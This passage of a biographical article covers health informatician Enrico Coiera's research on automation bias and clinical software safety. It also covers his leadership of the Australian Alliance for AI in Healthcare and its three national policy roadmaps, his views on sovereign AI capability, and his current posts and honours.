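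Most experts think the benefits of computers outweigh the harm they cause. Dean Sittig, who worked with Ash on the 2007 study, told Managed Care that electronic records had reduced errors by a factor of 10 or even 100. An American review of error databases found that computer systems played a part in under 1% of cases. But such databases include only errors that someone has noticed and reported, and Ash, Berg and Coiera had called these errors "silent" because they can go unnoticed. When the three returned to the subject in *The unintended consequences of health information technology revisited* (2016), they still found little data on how often the errors occur. They also noted that the same system had produced different outcomes in different organisations, which fits the second of Coiera's rules.

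### The 2020 forecast

Along with the four rules, Coiera forecast that by 2020 clinicians would work in "flexible virtual teams" that included computers, with the patient often in charge. Keyboards would be in museums, and an earring would whisper the patient's name to a forgetful doctor. He was partly joking, but he seriously expected that health systems would have to treat more people with relatively less money and fewer staff, so machines and patients would have to take over some of the work. He also thought that by 2020 people should regard avoidable harm from health care as a "wretched historical anomaly".

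He soon became gloomier. In a 2010 speech reported in Benton's *Warning of healthcare IT disaster*, he predicted a "health IT plane crash", a computer failure that would kill many people, and called it unavoidable. In a 2016 blog post, *Evidence-based health informatics*, he contrasted the "shiny gadget-laden paradise" of digital health with the dysfunctional systems that clinicians had to use.

Coiera gave his verdict on the forecast in an interview that Macquarie University summarised. The university's record of *Australian health IT sage looks back to the future* (2017) dates the piece to 29 September 2017, and the October 2018 date on the web page is only when it was last updated. With three years still to go, Coiera said that companies had held back progress and that patients were still at risk, so he thought the serious part of the forecast had failed as well as the earring. In 2004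 he had put more weight on culture and on the way people design health services.

### The move to Macquarie

CHI moved to Macquarie University in 2014 as part of the Australian Institute of Health Innovation (AIHI). Jeffrey Braithwaite, a health services researcher and former hospital executive, had founded AIHI with colleagues at UNSW in 2007 and continued as its director after the move. He also runs an AIHI research centre that studies how health services cope with pressure and adopt new practices. Johanna Westbrook leads another, the Centre for Health Systems and Safety Research.

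Westbrook had worked with Coiera long before they worked at the same institute. She led the first analysis of the 75-clinician experiment and studied the use of online evidence in hospitals. AIHI brought together her specialism, measuring the effects of new technology in hospitals, and CHI's work on designing it. She, Braithwaite and Coiera also took part in CareTrack, a 2012 study of how often Australian patients receive appropriate care.

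Several other colleagues worked with Coiera for years or took charge of whole areas of the centre's research.

| Collaborator | Work with Coiera |
|---|---|
| Farah Magrabi | Managed the Quick Clinical trial, then studied the safety of clinical software |
| Annie Lau | Biases in how people use search results, and later health technology for families |
| Richard Day, clinical pharmacologist | Quick Clinical trials and research on electronic prescribing |
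| Michael Kidd, GP and academic | Quick Clinical trials and the founding of the Australasian College |
| William Runciman, patient safety researcher | Analysis of computer-related safety incidents, and CareTrack |
| Nigel Lovell, biomedical engineer | Quick Clinical's search design |

### Automation bias and AI devices

The centre's current work on AI safety grew out of a concern about automation bias that its staff described in 2007. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Coiera and colleagues distinguished errors of omission, when a clinician misses something because the software gave no warning, from errors of commission, when a clinician follows wrong advice despite training and evidence to the contrary. They also described the reverse problem, in which clinicians dismiss warnings that matter.

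David Lyell, a researcher at CHI, tested for the bias with Magrabi, Coiera and others in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They had medical students prescribe for imaginary patients in a simulated system whose warnings were sometimes wrong or missing. The students acted on false alarms and overlooked dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to warn them. Students have less experience than practising doctors to help them spot the software's mistakes, so the results may overstate the problem in hospitals.

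A later experiment by another group suggests that experience helps only to a degree. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest estimate available. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers chose how many suggestions would be wrong, so the experiment can't show how often a real product would mislead anyone.

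Magrabi and Coiera have also studied safety problems outside the laboratory. In 2010 they analysed computer-related safety incidents with Runciman and Mei-Sing Ong, and in 2023 they reviewed automated methods for detecting safety problems in health software. With Lyell they examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about medical devices that use machine learning. They found that the causes extended well beyond the algorithms to the data people supplied and how people used the devices. These findings support the sociotechnical argument of 2004 with better evidence from actual incidents.

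The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. Its database relies on a reporting system built for all medical devices, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) questions how well that system captures the problems particular to AI. Automation bias also makes errors less likely to be reported, because a doctor who has accepted a device's wrong answer has no reason to report it.

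## National AI policy, present roles and honours

Coiera brings his safety concerns into national policy through AAAiH, the alliance he leads from AIHI. Its members include universities, government bodies, health services, companies, professional associations and consumer groups. AAAiH surveys and interviews organisations across the health system, then writes recommendations in a roadmap. It has no legal authority, so it tries to persuade governments and regulators to adopt them.

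The Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare (AAAiH) says it began work in 2018, although the University of York's *AAIP joins AAAiH* gives late 2017. According to Macquarie University's *International AI Alliance launched*, more than 50 organisations took part at first. AAAiH now has about 150 partners. When the first roadmap came out, the CRE in Digital Health, a research centre Coiera directed, listed three people who led AAAiH with him: Magrabi, the computer scientist Karin Verspoor, and David Hansen of CSIRO, the national science agency.

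### The first two roadmaps

| Roadmap | Main consultation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Survey with 152 responses | 24 in eight areas |
| November 2023 | Workshop with more than 30 national organisations | 16 in five areas |
| July 2026 | Survey of 96 organisations, then focus groups and interviews with 38 people | 28 in eight areas |

These consultations are a reasonable guide to what interested organisations want, but they can't show whether the proposals would work.

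The first roadmap, in 2021, whose respondents put patient safety and ethics first, set a target of a fully funded national plan for AI in healthcare by 2025. The second, the Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare's *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, kept that target. It also proposed a National AI in Healthcare Council to coordinate the regulators, and urgent warnings to clinicians about untested generative AI. To argue for more research money, it cited two findings: Australia had hosted none of 84 randomised trials of clinical AI published between 2018 and 2023, and AI received only 0.9% of the main public grants for medical research.

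A year later, Coiera reviewed the results at a conference, as The Medical Republic's *AI in health* reported. He had expected more resistance. The regulator of health professionals had issued a shared code on using AI, and the national safety commission had published guidelines for hospitals, though hospitals didn't have to follow them to keep their accreditation. There was still no council, and he had no results to report for consumers. The government had funded four centres to help businesses adopt AI, none of them for healthcare.

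The two main public research funders replied that they had awarded over $200 million to AI projects between 2015 and 2023. Coiera said this was still less than 1% of research spending. His figure is hard to reconcile with the 2023 roadmap, in which 0.9% came to about $12 million a year. Measured against the same annual total, $200 million over nine years would be about 1.7%, so he may have been using a narrower definition of AI research or a larger total.

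The end of 2025 passed without a national plan.

### The 2026 roadmap

The third roadmap, *Don't Walk. Run*, came out on 22 July 2026. Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2026) again ask first for a government-led national strategy. Instead of the council, they propose an expert group, which they think could respond faster than a conventional advisory committee.

Their governance proposals address a gap in the law. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices, checks AI software that a company intends for medical use. It doesn't check general chatbots, even when doctors use them for clinical work, because their makers don't sell them as medical products. The rules were also written when products stayed the same after approval, whereas an AI system may change with each update.

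Under the roadmap, every health organisation that uses AI clinically would need a process for choosing it, introducing it and monitoring patients' outcomes. Independent reviewers would check the process, for example during normal hospital accreditation. Coiera and colleagues also want to link the systems for reporting safety incidents. Each state collects its own reports, manufacturers report to the TGA, and general practice has no formal way to report them.

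They expect that generative AI will soon require someone to monitor patient records and electronic prescriptions in real time, which could catch some of the errors that people miss because of automation bias. The roadmap leaves some questions to future ethical guidelines, such as whether a clinic may refuse care to a patient who won't allow an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes).

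A survey of 772 Australian clinicians provides some evidence that guidance is needed. Mitchell's *Australian clinicians use AI to cut paperwork load* (2026) reports that 86% used AI at least several times a week and 85% used it without formal guidance. The survey came from Heidi, which makes an AI scribe, so it may have reached unusually keen users. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports the TGA's concern about "who's doing the diagnosing" when clinicians use scribes.

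The best-known consumer proposal is an AI "front door", the first place people would go with a health problem. Coiera and colleagues would add AI to existing government services such as the 1800 Medicare helpline and My Aged Care, the entry point to care for older people. A person could describe a problem in ordinary language, and the system would judge its urgency, give reliable information or book an appointment. The roadmap also calls for access for people with disabilities, people from other language backgrounds, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities.

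Coiera worries that technology companies will move into healthcare first. The Medical Republic's *Australia risks becoming ‘hostage to geopolitics’ over healthcare AI* reports that at the launch he cited ChatGPT's estimate that it answers 230 million health questions a week. He also rejected the companies' distinction between diagnosing patients and merely helping them understand health information: "If it walks like a duck, it probably is a duck."

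Some of the public services people first contact for care already use AI. According to APS AI Tracker's *Healthdirect Australia* (2026), the national health information service uses AI to support helpline nurses, run a symptom checker and take notes in GP consultations on 1800 Medicare. Healthdirect also plans to summarise health information inside commercial AI assistants, which would make a company the first point of contact. My Aged Care is a harder case because an official review found many problems with it, as Pulse+IT reported, and a better guide to the service can't make up for unavailable care.

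### Who controls the models

Sovereign AI capability is a country's ability to run, adapt and control the AI systems its services depend on. Coiera argued for it before the current roadmap. In 2020 he wrote an opinion piece headed "whoever controls the algorithms controls the world". In 2023 Coiera, Verspoor and Hansen warned that malicious floods of online messages during a disaster could cause panic and overwhelm health services.

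The 2026 roadmap has four recommendations on the subject:

1. Build enough local expertise and infrastructure to rely less on foreign suppliers.
2. Give health services the means to adjust AI to their own patients.
3. Invest in methods such as federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without handing over their raw records.
4. Provide the whole country with generative AI under Australian governance, which private companies might develop.

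Coiera's main argument is that Australia could lose access to language models from other countries. He asked what would happen if Australia built one into My Aged Care or My Health Record, the national patient record, and someone then switched it off because of an international dispute. He compared this with the first year of the covid pandemic, when Australia could not make its own vaccines and had trouble getting them.

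He suggested two cheaper alternatives to building a frontier model from scratch, which could cost tens of billions of dollars. Australia could adapt a powerful open-source model, or make an agreement with a foreign company that keeps its technology in Australia under Australian control. Adapting an open-source model gives better protection. A country has to keep manufacturing vaccines, but it can keep running its copy of a model for as long as it has the computers, even without further updates. An agreement protects services only if the company cannot withdraw the model when its own government tells it to.

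His second argument is that models should fit Australian patients and medical practice. In The Medical Republic's *AI leadership late, but welcome, says healthcare expert*, he gives the example of a parent who asks whether to vaccinate a child. The answer may depend on whether the model uses Australian or American guidelines. He also points to differences in the mix of illnesses that health services treat, and to the needs of Indigenous people. This is a good reason to adapt and test models locally, but a weaker one for controlling them, because a foreign model can also use Australian guidelines.

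That interview took place on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his department to coordinate policy across government. Coiera welcomed it as a little late but important. However, he wants the health department and existing health regulators to stay in charge of clinical AI, since general rules are unlikely to cover the specific risks to patients. He said healthcare probably had the most sophisticated AI regulation of any sector. That may be true of medical devices, but his own roadmap describes how general chatbots fall outside it.

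He also said that companies promise to protect patients' privacy but do not disclose how they might use the data to train models, or how easily someone might later re-identify a patient. He named no company. Under the roadmap, health organisations should deal with the risk of re-identification, but consent for training remains an open question. The 2023 version was firmer on consent, suggesting that professional codes might require clinicians to tell patients when their de-identified data is used to train AI.

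Annette Schmiede heads the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, a partner in the roadmap, and sees sovereignty as partly a problem of commercialisation. She told The Medical Republic that Australia does strong research but struggles to turn tested tools into widely used, locally owned products. Without a fair chance at local contracts, companies lose skilled staff and intellectual property overseas. Coiera and colleagues similarly propose that government help small firms with the cost of meeting regulations.

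A recent contract illustrates her point about purchasing. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* that Canberra's public health service chose a scribe from a local company, Faz Australia, over rival products. Such contracts help local firms survive, but they only partly reduce dependence on foreign suppliers if the product runs on a language model from overseas.

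### Speed and safety

In *Don’t walk. Run. Australia urged to accelerate AI in healthcare*, Coiera (2026) explains that "run" means quick and deliberate work on governance, staff skills, consumer engagement and research. He objects to Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" because in healthcare "the things you break tend to be people", and argues instead that the safeguards have to move fast.

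He took a similar position in 2023. Macquarie University's *Australia must benefit from AI in healthcare* quotes him calling for a pause on the clinical use of AI that was not medical grade, and in Hospital + Healthcare's *AI.Care 2023* he said that Australia "needs to move fast to safeguard patients". These positions are broadly compatible, because clinicians and patients are already using these tools and slow policy wouldn't stop them.

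But the roadmap also proposes speeding up adoption through "beacon" sites, where health services would use AI fully in routine care instead of running a small pilot. Each site would have a funded evaluation of its effects on patients and costs. This is a serious safeguard, though a full service exposes more people to an undetected fault than a pilot does. Coiera and colleagues want better safety monitoring immediately but do not require a working national system before new services open.

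The emphasis has also shifted since 2023, from pausing untested tools towards monitoring tools in use. Monitoring can detect some harms only after they have happened. In November 2024 Coiera said he knew of no compelling studies, for or against, on the effects of AI scribes. He has also warned that relying on AI may erode clinicians' diagnostic skills, especially among students who have not fully developed them. He proposes teaching safe use of AI in every clinical course, but this will take years to reach the whole workforce. His position would be more convincing if the roadmap scheduled the safeguards first, as well as treating them as most important.

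The federal government does not appear to have published a formal reply to the third roadmap, and detailed public criticism is hard to find. Related measures include a completed review of health AI law and almost $30 million for ten university projects, announced in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Unlocking the power of AI to transform healthcare*. Ageing Australia's *3rd National Policy Roadmap for AI* (2026) highlighted the roadmap's proposals for aged care.

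The lack of criticism is weak evidence of agreement, because AAAiH includes so many of the people who might comment. The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences has also called for investment in safe AI, but according to Macquarie University's *AI in Health*, AAAiH members made up almost a third of those at the meeting behind its report.

### Posts in late 2026

Coiera is professor of medical informatics at Macquarie University, director of CHI, and founder and lead of AAAiH.

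Coiera is the director of CHI, not the head of AIHI, although Clay calls him "AIHI Director" in the university's July 2026 release, *Roadmap proposes AI ‘front door’ to healthcare*. Coiera signed both the roadmap and his August article as director of CHI, and Clay gives him the same title in *Enrico Coiera awarded AIDH Life Membership*. Braithwaite signed a letter as AIHI's founding director in October 2025, and Pulse+IT's *Macquarie University* still gave him that title in December. The mistake probably arose because AIHI has several directors. In the *AIHI Recruitment Prospectus*, Braithwaite calls Coiera, Westbrook and Henry Cutler his "fellow directors".

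Three other roles appear in older profiles but not among the titles Coiera used in 2026:

- **Research centre.** The Conversation lists him as director of the Centre of Research Excellence in Digital Health, which the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) funded. It was active by 2017, and such grants normally last five years, so it has probably ended.
- **Fellowship.** He signed the 2023 roadmap as an NHMRC Leadership Investigator. This is also normally a five-year grant, so he may still hold it.
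- **Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.** He joined this international body in 2020. His appointment has probably ended, but there is no clear end date.

### Honours

| Year | Honour | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Fellow, American College of Medical Informatics | Significant and sustained contributions to the field |
| 2002 | First president, Australasian College of Health Informatics | An office rather than an award |
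| 2015 | François Grémy Award for Excellence | Excellence in the field; the highest award of the International Medical Informatics Association |
| 2018 | Fellow, Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences | Theory and applied research used in decision support, clinical communication and patient safety |
| 2025 | Distinguished Fellow, American College of Medical Informatics | Leadership in clinical communication, patient safety and global health informatics infrastructure |

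Coiera was the first non-American to become a Distinguished Fellow of the American college. He told Macquarie University that academics get used to hearing "no", so it meant a lot to hear that his work was important. He also credited his long-standing collaborators.

He also has life membership of the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, its highest honour. The award is for long service to the institute and to two older bodies, including the college he first led. Clay singles out a fellowship programme, the first of its kind in Australia, that Coiera's research centre set up with the college in 2017 to train future leaders in health informatics.
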